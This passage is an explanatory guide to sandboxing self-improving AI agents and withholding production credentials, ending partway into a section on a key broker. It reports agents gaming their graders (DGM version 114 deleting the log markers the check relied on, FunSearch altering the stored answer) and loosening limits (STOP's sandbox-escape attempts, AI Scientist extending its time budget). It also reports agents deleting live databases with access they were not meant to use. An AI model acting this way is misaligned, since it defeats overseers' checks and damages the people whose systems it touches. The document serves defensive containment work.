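# Sandboxing self-improvement experiments without production credentials

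## Self-modifying agents, meta-edits and sandboxes

A self-modifying agent is an AI agent that can rewrite parts of the program it runs on. An AI agent, in the current sense, is a large language model with a scaffold, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory around the model. The model produces text, and the scaffold chooses what the model reads, executes the commands it writes, keeps notes between steps and ends the run. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffold" in nearly the same way and notes that other researchers call it a harness.

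An agent can change itself by retraining its model, which alters the model's numerical weights, or by rewriting its scaffold and leaving the model unchanged. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse. This is plausible because a scaffold is mostly text files, so a researcher can compare two versions line by line and restore the old one.

The idea of self-modifying agents predates language models. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, in the early 1980s, stored its own problem-solving rules as data that it could generate, modify and test, although its success depended heavily on a human user who removed the bad ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design of 2003, would rewrite its code only after proving mathematically that the rewrite would be an improvement. Nobody can supply such a proof for practical AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues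 (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a new testing tool, which may help an agent in one set-up and confuse it in another. Their system instead makes the change, runs the changed agent and keeps it if it still works. This approach needs a sandbox because, if the only way to learn what an edit does is to run it, somebody has to run the bad edits too.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

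The task agent is the part of the scaffold that does the assigned work, such as fixing a bug, and the meta agent is the part that proposes and applies changes to the agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a single coding program fills both roles, on the reasoning that editing its own code is also a coding task. The run starts from a first version, called the founder, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues deliberately kept simple. It consists of a frozen language model (one whose weights do not change), a tool that runs shell commands and a tool that views or overwrites whole files.

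Each cycle begins with the archive, the store of earlier versions and their scores. The DGM draws a parent from it at random, with weights that favour high scorers and count against versions that already have many offspring. If version $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of the benchmark tasks and has $n_i$ working children, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

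A version that solves 20% of the tasks and has no children has a weight of about 0.047. A version that solves 50% has a weight of 0.5 with no children and 0.05 with nine working children. At that point, the search is about as likely to branch from the childless 20% version as from the 50% version.

Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then describes one general improvement in a bug-tracker ticket. The parent makes that change to its own codebase, and the modified version is the child. The grader, the program that scores a version, then runs the child on benchmark tasks. On SWE-bench, a set of real GitHub issues, it runs ten tasks at first, fifty more if the child can still edit files, and another 140 for the strongest candidates. Children that run and can still edit a codebase enter the archive even if they score below their parents.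 The DGM discards the others, which were almost half of the children on SWE-bench.

After 80 cycles, the best version solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from the founder's 20.0%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account for general readers from one of the groups that built the system, lists the ordinary edits behind these gains, including a step that validates patches, better file viewing, and a history of earlier attempts and why they failed.

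Self-improvement in the strict sense, where the editor itself improves, accounts for only part of the gain. In one control, the founder did the editing for every generation, so the task agent could improve while the editing program stayed the same. That control reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, a gain of 19 points compared with the full system's 30. On the smaller set of Polyglot tasks that steered the search, it reached 28.0%, compared with the full system's 38.0%. The archive seems to have mattered more than the improving editor. A variant that always built on its latest working child reached only 23.0% on SWE-bench and made no progress on Polyglot.

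### What Hyperagents made editable

The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent which gets better at its task also gets better at editing itself, which is reasonable for coding. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that getting better at writing poetry does not make an agent better at rewriting its own code. The DGM could not have fixed this limitation itself, because o1 diagnosed the next improvement in a step outside the code that the agent could edit.

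DGM-Hyperagents drops the separate diagnosis and combines the task agent and the meta agent in one program, and the meta agent may rewrite all of it, including its own code. The initial meta agent is little more than a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase at a given path. It also receives the location of earlier evaluation results and the number of cycles left. As in the DGM, each cycle draws a parent, lets it produce a child, then scores and stores the child. The meta agent cannot change the grader, the task data or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

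Over five runs, the median held-out test score rose from 0.060 to 0.372 for writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot, and from 0.0 to 0.710 for predicting whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper. The agent never sees these tests, and their results don't guide its edits. When the initial meta agent was kept fixed for the whole run, the medians were 0.213 for robot rewards and 0.0 for paper review. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the system improved from 0.084 to 0.267, a gain close to the DGM's, although it has no components built specifically for coding.

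The paper-review figure somewhat overstates the system's improvement. The initial agent scored zero because the grader could not read the format of its answers. An intermediate version that accepted 99% of papers scored 0.49, so about one half is a fairer starting point than zero. For comparison, a reviewer written by hand for an earlier project scored 0.630.

### Ordinary edits and meta-edits

A meta-edit is a change to the meta agent, and so to how the agent makes later changes. Suppose an agent extracts totals from invoices. An ordinary edit adds a line to its prompt telling it to treat the comma as a decimal point on German invoices. The next test run shows whether the totals are right.

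Suppose the meta agent reads the logs of every failed invoice before it proposes a change, and an edit makes it read only the five most recent failures. The edit doesn't change the result for any invoice that day, so the new version gets the same score as its parent. But every later change is based on only five cases, and the version's descendants inherit the rule until one of them happens to rewrite it.

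Most of the meta-edits in *Hyperagents* were more helpful, and none were in the founder's instructions. Some versions gained code that recorded scores across generations and computed whether they were rising or falling. Others kept a memory file with notes on which earlier versions had done best and what to combine next. One added a check for lopsided answers, which flagged the version that accepted 99% of papers. After the correction, that version's accuracy rose to 63%. Another read the number of cycles left and recommended bold changes early and cautious ones near the end.

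Meta-edits are harder to distinguish from other edits in the DGM. When it gave itself a tool that replaced single strings instead of whole files, the tool helped with both benchmark tasks and the next self-edit. A change to anything used for both benchmark tasks and self-editing is therefore also a meta-edit, even if no one intended it as one.

### Do meta-edits carry over to new tasks?

Because a meta-edit can leave today's score untouched, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues needed a measure of what a meta agent goes on to produce. They call it improvement@k, or imp@k. Take a meta agent and a starting task agent $A$. Hold the meta agent fixed, let it generate up to $k$ new task agents from $A$ and its descendants, and compare the best of them with $A$:

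$$\text{imp@}k = \max_{A' \in \{A^1,\dots,A^k\}} \text{score}(A') - \text{score}(A)$$

In the experiments, $k$ was 50. The researchers picked the agent with the best validation score and reported its gain on separate test tasks.

With this measure they tested whether a meta agent developed on some tasks could help with others. They took one version from each of five runs on paper review and robot rewards, choosing it for the gains its descendants had made, with distant descendants counting for less, rather than for its own score. The new task was maths grading. The agent received an Olympiad-level problem, a candidate solution, reference solutions and marking guidelines, and had to predict which of four grades a human expert had given. To separate the two parts of the agent, they went back through the code changes behind each chosen version and deleted either every change to the meta agent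 or every change to the task agent. Each combination then ran for 50 cycles, with the meta agent reset to its starting state at every cycle.

| What the researchers transferred | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
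| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The meta agent alone provides nearly all of the benefit. Results in the task-agent row vary, however, and one run reached 0.56, matching the weaker meta-agent runs. Task code from another domain can therefore work occasionally, but five runs are too few to estimate how often.

The size of the contrast also needs careful interpretation, because the founder's task agent again started at 0.0 due to its output format, so part of the 0.620 comes from learning to submit a readable grade. The comparison is also with a meta agent whose whole instruction is one line and which, in most runs, gained almost nothing in 50 attempts. In a longer test of 200 cycles, in which the meta agent could change, versions that started from transferred agents reached 0.640 and versions that started from the founder reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically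 significant. Transfer clearly sped up improvement, but it is unclear whether it produced a better final agent.

Useful meta-edits can therefore carry over to tasks they weren't developed on. Faulty ones may too, but this is an inference that the ablation did not test, because the researchers had picked every transferred meta agent for the success of its descendants. A transfer copies all of the meta agent's code, and a rule such as "read only the five latest failures" isn't specific to invoices, so it would work the same way on tax forms. Selection by score would tend to remove faults that lower descendants' scores, but not faults that leave those scores unchanged.

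Scaffold edits can also remain useful when the underlying model is replaced. Zhang, Hu and colleagues took the DGM's best SWE-bench agent, developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, while the founder agent solved 19.0% with the same model. On Polyglot, a similar swap left an advantage of just over one point, so the benefit does not reliably carry over.

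All of this evidence comes from frozen models, since replaced by newer ones, running on fixed benchmarks inside an outer loop that the agents could not change, except in one preliminary test. In *Hyperagents*, improvement levelled off within a few hundred cycles, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Neither paper can settle whether a stronger model in the same loop would level off later or write faults that are harder to spot.

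### Sandboxes and production credentials

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can read, write, run, spend and contact, whatever the program tries to do. That last condition matters most when agents edit themselves, because an edit may delete a rule in the agent's prompt or a check inside one of its tools, but not a limit that the operating system or the network enforces from outside. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran all their agents in isolated sandboxes with time and resource limits, limited network access and no ability to modify the host machine, and the *Hyperagents* experiments used containers under similar limits. A sandbox restricts how far the consequences of an edit can spread, but it doesn't make the edit correct. Sakana AI found DGM agents that had faked their own test logs, all within the sandbox.

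A production credential is any key, token, password or machine identity that lets its holder read or change a live system. (A machine identity is a standing permission that belongs to a computer, so that any program on it can act without typing a password.)

Isolating an experiment limits which systems its code can reach. Withholding such credentials is a separate protection that limits what the code can do on those systems. For example, the invoice agent might run in a sandbox that can connect only to the company's accounts database, so that it can fetch test invoices. If the sandbox also contains the password the live system uses to write to that database, a faulty edit to the agent can alter real accounts without escaping the sandbox, because the connection is permitted and the database accepts the login. Without the password, the database would reject the write.

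Conversely, withholding credentials offers little protection if the sandbox's isolation is weak and a faulty edit gets code onto the host machine. There the code can fill the disk, reach internal services that require no login, or pick up credentials that other programs have left in their configuration files.

Running an experiment without any credentials is hard when the language model is accessed through a provider's API, as it was in these experiments, because the calls have to be billed to someone's key. That key can end up in unexpected places, such as agent logs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues committed to removing API keys from their logs before releasing them.

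## How meta-edits go wrong

Reading only the five latest failures is one fault a meta agent can have, and other faults need different controls. An edit can make the agent worse at its work, or waste time or money. It can raise the score without improving the work, or loosen a limit on the agent. It can also do no harm at first but make later generations worse.

These five kinds are grouped by effect, because anyone choosing a control has to know what it should prevent or detect. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) instead sorts risks by where a change takes hold: the agent's stored memories and tools, the model's weights, the evaluation, the computers it runs on, or the procedure that produces the next change. That scheme helps locate a fault but is less useful for judging how much the fault matters, since a bad line in a memory file may waste one cycle or mislead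 every later version.

Some of the best-documented cases are edits to a task prompt or to experiment code, where damage shows sooner and researchers can trace its cause. These are not meta-edits in the strict sense, but they also come from a language model rewriting text or code.

### Edits that make the agent worse

One of the agents in the *Hyperagents* experiments kept a memory file while it worked on paper review, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues print several entries from it. In the first, the agent compared two earlier versions. Generation 55 was right about 63% of papers but harsh, accepting only 25% of all papers and only 38% of those the conferences had accepted. Generation 64 was right about 61% and accepted 53%. The agent rated generation 64 as the best balance and recommended combining it with the critical reasoning of generation 55.

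Twenty minutes later, a new entry listed generation 66 with 52% accuracy and a 94% acceptance rate. According to the entry, this was because the changes made in generation 65 had "over-corrected". The earlier advice may have prompted those changes, but the entries don't show whether it did.

The accuracy figure understates the damage. The numbers for generations 55 and 64 are consistent with a test set split evenly between accepted and rejected papers. On such a set, a reviewer with 52% accuracy and a 94% acceptance rate approves about 92% of the papers that the conferences rejected, so it hardly filters papers anymore. Because each version ran on at most 100 papers, the drop in accuracy from 61% to 52% could be chance, but the jump in the acceptance rate from 53% to 94% is too large for that. A gate (the fixed set of checks that an edit must pass before the loop keeps it) that checked only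 accuracy might have passed this version.

Three minutes after the diagnosis, the agent recorded a fix. The new prompt listed specific grounds for rejection, set numerical thresholds, and made rejection the default in borderline cases. The entry's target of 62–64% accuracy is a forecast.

The faulty edit was an ordinary change to a task prompt, and it showed up in the next scores. The meta-edit in the story is the memory file, which made the quick diagnosis possible. If the faulty edit had been to the memory file, for example by recording acceptance rates under the wrong generation numbers, it would not have shown up in the scores so quickly.

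A version that scores below its parent can be worth keeping as a starting point for later versions, though that is not a reason to give it real work. The line of descent that led to the DGM's best SWE-bench agent includes two such versions, at cycles 4 and 56. A rule that rejected every lower-scoring version would have cut off that line. Keeping the two versions was safe because the search could still branch from others in the archive. In the variant that always built on the latest version, Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that one poor self-edit made later gains harder.

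How often edits make things worse depends heavily on the model. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes an early experiment in which a program for improving other programs also rewrote its own code. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs (12%) produced an improvement of at least 3%. With Mixtral, a smaller open model, the changes were mostly harmless, but performance slowly declined. Both models are long out of date, so the rate has little bearing on current systems. However, the paper names a limitation that still applies, which is that any attempt at improvement may lower performance and leave a weaker editor to make the next attempt.

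### Edits that waste time or money

The best-known cases of waste come from The AI Scientist, a 2024 system from Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia that proposed machine-learning experiments, wrote and ran the code, and wrote papers on the results. It edited its experiment code, not its own scaffold. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports three incidents. In one run, the system added a command that made the experiment script relaunch itself, and the number of running processes grew until a person stepped in. In another, it saved a checkpoint at every update step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments exceeded the time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of speeding up the code.

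Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) also discuss these incidents in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts of unexpected AI behaviour. In one case, the system changed its two-hour budget to four hours. The developers told them that such attempts are easy to spot and patch at current capabilities, but were less sure about a more devious agent.

The 2026 account describes a controlled sandbox, but the original paper reports minimal direct sandboxing, which fits the incidents better. A container with a process limit and a disk quota would have ended the first two incidents without human intervention, and a timer outside the script would have stopped the experiment at two hours, whatever time limit the script contained.

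Failed edits waste more compute when an agent is editing itself, because every edit has to go through evaluation. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the DGM that bases some of its edits on comparisons between several logs. In its SWE-bench run, the system made 24 self-edits and 200 test runs in about 96 hours on eight H100 processors, or about four hours per edit. The paper lists budget lost to failed edits among the system's limitations.

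A meta-edit can also raise the cost of every later cycle. Suppose the invoice agent's meta agent reads one log before each change, and an edit makes it reread the logs of all earlier versions. Cycle 80 then reads 80 logs, and the whole run reads 3,240 logs instead of 80. The extra reading may improve the edits slightly, and a grader that measures only accuracy will then score them higher. The score doesn't show that most of the budget now goes on rereading. A cap on total spending eventually stops the run, but finding the cause requires a record of the cost per cycle.

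### Edits that raise the score without improving the work

The DGM's faked test logs came from its underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote out a command and its output as ordinary text without running anything when its context had grown very long. One printed example lists six passed tests and a total running time, although no tests were run. Sakana AI adds that these logs entered the agent's context, so the agent later proceeded as if its changes had passed.

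Zhang, Hu and colleagues then applied the DGM to this problem. They replaced the usual objective with a measure of false tool-use claims and ran 150 cycles, testing each version on three SWE-bench tasks. The scaffold wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool ran, so the same markers in the model's own text meant it was imitating a tool call. A version could earn up to one point for logs without imitated calls and, once it had managed that, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model.

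Version 96 scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool calls and tried several remedies, including deleting claimed tool output from the text when no tool had run. Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. The second edit removed the log markers that the check searched for, although the instructions forbade changing them, and stored the same information in another format. The check then found no markers, even though the model could invent tool results as freely as before.

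This edit looks like code cleanup. Its comment describes replacing text markers with a structured format, which a hurried reviewer might well approve. The sandbox did not block the edit because the agent changed only a file it was allowed to change. The researchers found the gaming because the archive preserves every edit, so they could read what had changed just before the score reached its maximum.

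The checking functions had already been hidden from the agent as a precaution. Gaming happened more often when they were visible, but hiding them did not prevent this case, because the grader relied on markers that the agent's own code wrote. The grader was in the fixed part of the system, the files and services that the agent cannot write to, but its evidence came from the editable part.

Held-out tests would probably have missed the fault as well. Version 114 would have done equally well on three new tasks, because the same check would have searched the same kind of log for the same absent markers. Held-out tests catch tricks that depend on particular tasks, such as memorised answers. Catching a trick in the measurement itself requires a second measurement that the agent's files cannot influence. Here, a record of commands kept by the operating system would have shown which tests had run.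 *Hyperagents* likewise acknowledges that one of its own safeguards, keeping test tasks away from the agent, prevents leaks but doesn't eliminate gaming of the training score.

The problem also occurs outside the DGM. Dharna and colleagues quote a developer of FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, who saw it alter the grader's stored copy of the correct answer, which it could do because the program under test shared memory with the grader. Other false scores come from ordinary programming errors. In STOP, one edit returned predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the grader reported an accuracy of over 1000%. That score was obviously wrong, but a similar error that added three percentage points would have looked like progress, and the loop would have selected for it.

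Graders are wrong often enough that an honest agent can receive a false score. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) covers 123 rounds in which agents developed skills for a robot. Over those rounds, people made 113 numbered repairs to the surrounding harness, about twice as many as the agents' accepted changes to the skill library. Most of the repairs corrected what the agents were told, what they remembered or what they were rewarded for. Some began with an agent's own diagnosis, which it gave when it declined a task.

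*Organon* (2026), which studies agents that revise their own search tools, also reports that the agents found several measurement faults. One tool had counted stored measurements as new samples, which made its estimates look better supported than they were. The agent then required fresh measurements. It caught defects like this by comparing what a component had done with what it was meant to do, and several of them would never have shown up in a score. Agents can therefore help to find false scores, but the DGM case is a good reason not to rely on them alone.

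### Edits that loosen a limit

A limit may be a cap on spending, a ban on certain tools or the model's refusal of harmful requests. An edit loosens a limit when the new version can do something the old one could not. In STOP, GPT-4 tried to run code outside the sandbox in 0.42% of 10,000 proposed improvements and GPT-3.5 in 0.12%, and a written warning did not lower either rate.

Less than 1% sounds small, but self-improving agents make many edits. If each edit carried an independent chance of 0.42%, the probability of at least one attempt in a run of 80 edits would be

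$$1-(1-0.0042)^{80}\approx 0.29$$

and for 1,000 edits it would be about 0.985. This only illustrates how small rates add up. The rates themselves come from two old models that started from a single program, and current models may be better or worse.

Selection can make such edits more common than you would expect from how often the model writes them. When the STOP researchers did not strictly enforce the budget on model calls, most of the early programs kept to it anyway. But programs that ignored the budget performed better, so the improver rated them higher. Revisions also often dropped the written limits in the name of simplification. This can happen without any intention to escape, as long as a limit reduces performance and the loop rewards performance.

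Limits can weaken even where no line of code mentions them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that models retrained on their own output became less safe even when the output contained nothing explicitly harmful. Some changes to an agent's workflow, such as adding a step that combines several answers into one, could also raise the rate of unsafe behaviour. A reviewer who searched the edits for deleted safety rules would have found none, so the only way to notice such a change is to test the new version's behaviour.

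The AI Scientist's attempt to double its time limit belongs here as much as under waste. It also illustrates the remedy, which is to enforce limits outside the code the agent can edit. Suppose a line in the invoice agent's code allows 100 model calls per run, and an edit removes the line as clutter. If that line was the only limit, the agent can now spend without limit. If the calls pass through a broker, a service outside the sandbox that holds the provider's key and counts the calls, the 101st call still fails, because the deleted line was only a reminder of a limit the broker enforces.

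### Edits that spoil later generations

Liu and colleagues warn that an erroneous self-edit "can persist in later descendants", so they believe self-modifying agents carry different risks from static models. They offer this as a consideration for anyone building on their work, not as a measured result.

STOP reports that GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed an improver that did no harm to the task solution but damaged the improver's own code. One such version replaced strings at random, with a low probability for each line. If that probability were 1%, a ten-line solution would remain unchanged about 90% of the time, but a 200-line improver would do so only about 13% of the time. This version would therefore look harmless on short tasks but would probably damage its own code when run on itself.

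Other faults cause no failures until conditions change. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks permission before every protected action. An edit makes it store the answer and check again only when the version number of its access token changes. The new program passes the whole test suite and runs more efficiently. Later, the service introduces delegated permissions, which someone further up the chain can revoke without changing that version number, and the agent keeps using a permission that has been revoked. In the paper's experiments, after a change of this sort, selection by old scores kept the same unsafe programs in 22 of 48 runs, although every affected archive held a correct alternative.

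An agent's memory of its own past can do similar damage. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* describes a coding agent that bypasses a permission check during one repair and saves the workaround as a general skill. The agent then uses the skill in later tasks with no record of the circumstances that produced it. A faked test log is a similar false memory, and the robotics study concludes that even a capable agent is misled by its own history.

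Selection by score is a weak defence, because in the DGM a fault that appears only in a version's descendants does not lower that version's chance of becoming a parent. The Mendel Gödel Machine inherits a different rule, which scores a candidate parent on the results of all its descendants as well as its own. This should gradually steer the search away from edits whose descendants do badly. It would not steer the search away from the stored permission, which does not lower any score until the service's rules change.

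### What a sandbox bounds and what it cannot detect

A sandbox limits the damage that all five kinds of fault can do outside it, and it caps waste. It does not detect false scores like that of version 114 of the DGM, which read, wrote and ran only what it was allowed to. It also does not detect inherited faults, because a harmful rule in a meta agent is a few lines of permitted text in a permitted file. Finding these two kinds of fault takes tests, records that the agent can't alter, and people who read the edits.

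Production credentials widen the damage in every case. Liu and colleagues ran their agents in containers with no network access and with read-only access to the host's files. They warn that access to production systems, external APIs or outside storage could let unintended changes spread in ways that are hard to audit or reverse. If the invoice agent could write to the live accounts database, rolling it back to an earlier version would restore its old code but not correct the wrong totals already in the company's books.

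| Kind of fault | Damage inside a sandbox | Possible damage with production credentials | Control that bounds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the agent worse | Lower scores, and cycles spent on weak descendants | Wrong entries in live records | A gate that checks the pattern of errors as well as accuracy; rollback to an earlier version |
| Wastes time or money | Lost computing time, storage and model budget, up to the cap | Large bills, and live services slowed by repeated calls | Caps on time, processes, storage and spending, all enforced from outside the editable part |
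| Raises the score without improving the work | Overrated versions in the archive, and false research findings | A version that doesn't work enters service with an excellent record | A grader whose evidence the agent cannot edit; a second, independent measurement; human review of the edits behind a sudden gain |
| Loosens a limit | Any action that the outer limits still permit | Any reading, change or deletion that the credential permits | Limits enforced by the operating system, the network or a broker; tests of behaviour for limits that exist only in the model |
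| Spoils later generations | A line of descendants that has to go, sometimes long after the edit | Failures in live systems when conditions change, with the cause many versions back | Tests of what a version's descendants do; fresh tests whenever conditions change; an archive that keeps the founder intact |

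## Credentials and data to withhold

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder, Jer Crane, quoted in Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched for an API token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the rental firms lost reservations and new signups, and some could not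 find records for people who had come to pick up their cars.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the essentials. Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. The token in this incident covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make it obvious which kind to pick. Deletions through the API also took effect immediately, while users of the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo the same deletion. Railway recovered the data and has since added the same 48-hour window to the API.

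Railway's servers received a valid token and did what they would have done for a deployment script, so the agent did not break through any barrier.

In the best-known earlier case, from July 2025, the agent did not have to search for a token. Jason Lemkin, a tech entrepreneur, was testing the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building and hosting apps. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, although Lemkin had told it not to proceed without human approval. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but Vanlightly recounts that he tried one anyway and recovered his data. Replit's chief executive promised several fixes, including separating development databases from production ones (SFist, 2025).

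*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's live environment for the test one and destroyed the database. Backups restored only part of the data.

These are anecdotes, so they give no failure rate, and they involve ordinary coding agents, not self-modifying ones. The agents' later explanations are also weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible reason whether or not it was the cause. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment, which may be true. The Replit agent was wrong about the rollback. Still, in both cases a written prohibition did not stop the agent from using access it already had.

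### The access inventory

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of giving an agent access into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with the agent's access. In a self-improvement experiment, the likelihood is especially hard to estimate because the program changes every cycle. The team can control the possible damage more easily because it decides what the program can access before the first cycle.

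An access inventory lists every system the experiment touches and, for each, the weakest permission the experiment needs and a substitute that needs no permission. A team can draw one up in five steps.

1. Follow one cycle from the choice of a parent to the grading of the child, and write down every outside system that any step contacts. Launch scripts and configuration files name most of them. To find more, run the founder once with all outside connections blocked and logged, then read the list of failed attempts.
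2. For each system, describe the operation as a verb and an object. "Read 300 closed bug reports" leads to a narrow permission, whereas "access to the bug tracker" tends to end in an administrator's login.
3. Find the weakest permission that allows the operation, and trace what else that permission can set off.
4. Choose a substitute, and write beside it what the experiment loses.
5. For each credential that remains, name an owner, an expiry date and a place outside the sandbox where it will stay. If a system has no line in the inventory, the agent gets no access to it.

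Tracing what each permission can trigger may change the inventory a good deal. In many companies, a change to the main branch of a source repository starts the deployment pipeline, which puts the code into service using its own credentials. An agent with write access to the repository can therefore change the live product without holding a production password. Permission to publish a package lets an agent run code on the machine of anyone who installs the next version. Permission to read a mailbox gives an agent the password-reset links that arrive there, and a cloud role that can create other roles has no real limit on the access it can gain.

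A read-only login to a live database is still a production credential and warrants the same suspicion, because its holder can copy customer records into a prompt or slow the service with a heavy query.

Most access can happen before or after the run. An engineer can usually export the data and copy it into the sandbox beforehand, then make any writes afterward, once somebody has reviewed the result. Calls to the language model are the main exception, because the agent needs them throughout the run.

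*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent whose sandboxes never contain credentials, scoring programs or hidden test data. Data volumes are read-only, and the network is off by default. The agents cannot publish anything, so Ganesan deposited the results and posted them to public leaderboards himself. The system improved on published results for four open problems in quantum information in six days, with about $180 in model usage, which shows that an agent can do useful work without credentials. The evidence on self-improvement is thinner. The system tried only once to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, and the gate rejected it on cost. The discoveries came from the original scaffold.

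#### Least privilege for a program that changes

Security engineers call the underlying rule least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its work requires. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) wrote *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper for a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The paper drew over 600 responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and the project is still collecting comments.

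In an experiment, the team can base permissions on the question under study rather than on what the agent requests, even though version 40 of a self-modifying agent may work quite differently from the original. If version 40 tries to reach the live bug tracker, the attempt fails, the log records it, and a person decides whether the next run should include more bug reports. Version 40 may score lower without the extra access, but that loss is tolerable. Withholding the access also keeps versions comparable, because otherwise a child could beat its parent merely by having more to work with.

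*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, supports this arrangement. It advises organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, to give each agent a separate identity with its own keys, and to deny agents write access to logs. CyberScoop notes that the guidance also leaves it to system designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. The advice covers agents in general, but the ban on changing their own privileges matters most for agents whose normal job is to change themselves. If the permissions are in a file the agent can edit, a meta-edit can grant new ones.

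Asking a person to approve each use of a powerful credential is a poor alternative to withholding it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, warns that frequent requests train people to click "allow" without reading. A loop with five approval requests per cycle would produce 400 requests over 80 cycles.

### Substitutes for live access and what they lose

Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real data, needs no access to customer records once someone has written the generator. But it contains only the irregularities that the generator's author thought of. If every synthetic invoice puts the total on the last line, the invoice agent can raise its score by always reading the last line, and then fail on real invoices that end with a payment notice.

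Scrubbed data is real data with names, account numbers and other identifying details removed. It keeps more of the irregularities of real records than synthetic data does. A good scrubber replaces each customer with the same invented customer everywhere, so that records still match across tables. But scrubbing can remove the details that trigger a bug. If a bug occurs only when a surname contains an "ß", and the scrubber changes every surname to "Customer 1", "Customer 2" and so on, the bug report is still in the set but nobody can reproduce the bug. Scrubbed records may also identify people through combinations of details, such as an unusual amount on a known date, so they shouldn't be kept anywhere more public than the sandbox.

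A simulated service is a small local program that answers like the real one. It is especially suitable for payments and messaging because tests don't charge cards or email customers. But it reproduces only the behavior its developer knows about, so it may lack the failures of a real service, which can time out, reject the fifth request in a second, or accept a payment and then lose the confirmation. Engineers can improve the simulation by recording real responses in advance, including failures, and replaying them. Even then, an agent may adapt to quirks of the simulation and score higher without working any better with the live service.

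A read-only snapshot is a copy of a database from one moment, with the real volume of data and its oddities. The agent works on a fresh writable copy for each version, so a destructive edit takes a few minutes to undo. The snapshot goes stale, and it does not reproduce other users changing records at the same time. It also contains the original's customer data, so it protects the live system from damage but does not keep that data confidential unless somebody scrubs it first.

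Instead of using the original source code repository, the agent can work in a local copy with no connection to it, and can commit, branch and delete freely there. It loses contact with reviewers and the company's own test servers, which matters for experiments on working with people but hardly at all for experiments on fixing bugs. Old passwords often remain in a repository's history after someone deletes them from the current files, so copying only the latest files is safer than making a full clone.

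A broker preserves the most realism because the real service still responds, but it leaves some real authority in place. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox in which the Git client holds a credential that only a proxy outside the sandbox accepts. The proxy verifies the credential, checks the requested operation (for example, that it pushes only to the configured branch), and then attaches the real GitHub token. If an agent copied its own credential into a public file, nobody could use it to log in to GitHub. The agent can still push bad code to the permitted branch, so that branch must not trigger a deployment.

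### A broker for the model key

The model's API key is the hardest credential to withhold. Running an open-weight model on the team's own hardware would remove the need for a key, but the team would have to supply that hardware and might have to accept a weaker model. The team could also keep the program that calls the model outside the sandbox and run only the agent's commands inside, which Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls decoupling the brain from the hands. This works well for an ordinary coding agent, but in a self-improvement experiment the program that calls the model is part of the scaffold that the agent rewrites, so it has to run inside the sandbox.

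The remaining option is to let the scaffold make calls without the key. The broker runs on a separate machine, or at least as a separate user that the agent cannot control. It handles a run as follows.

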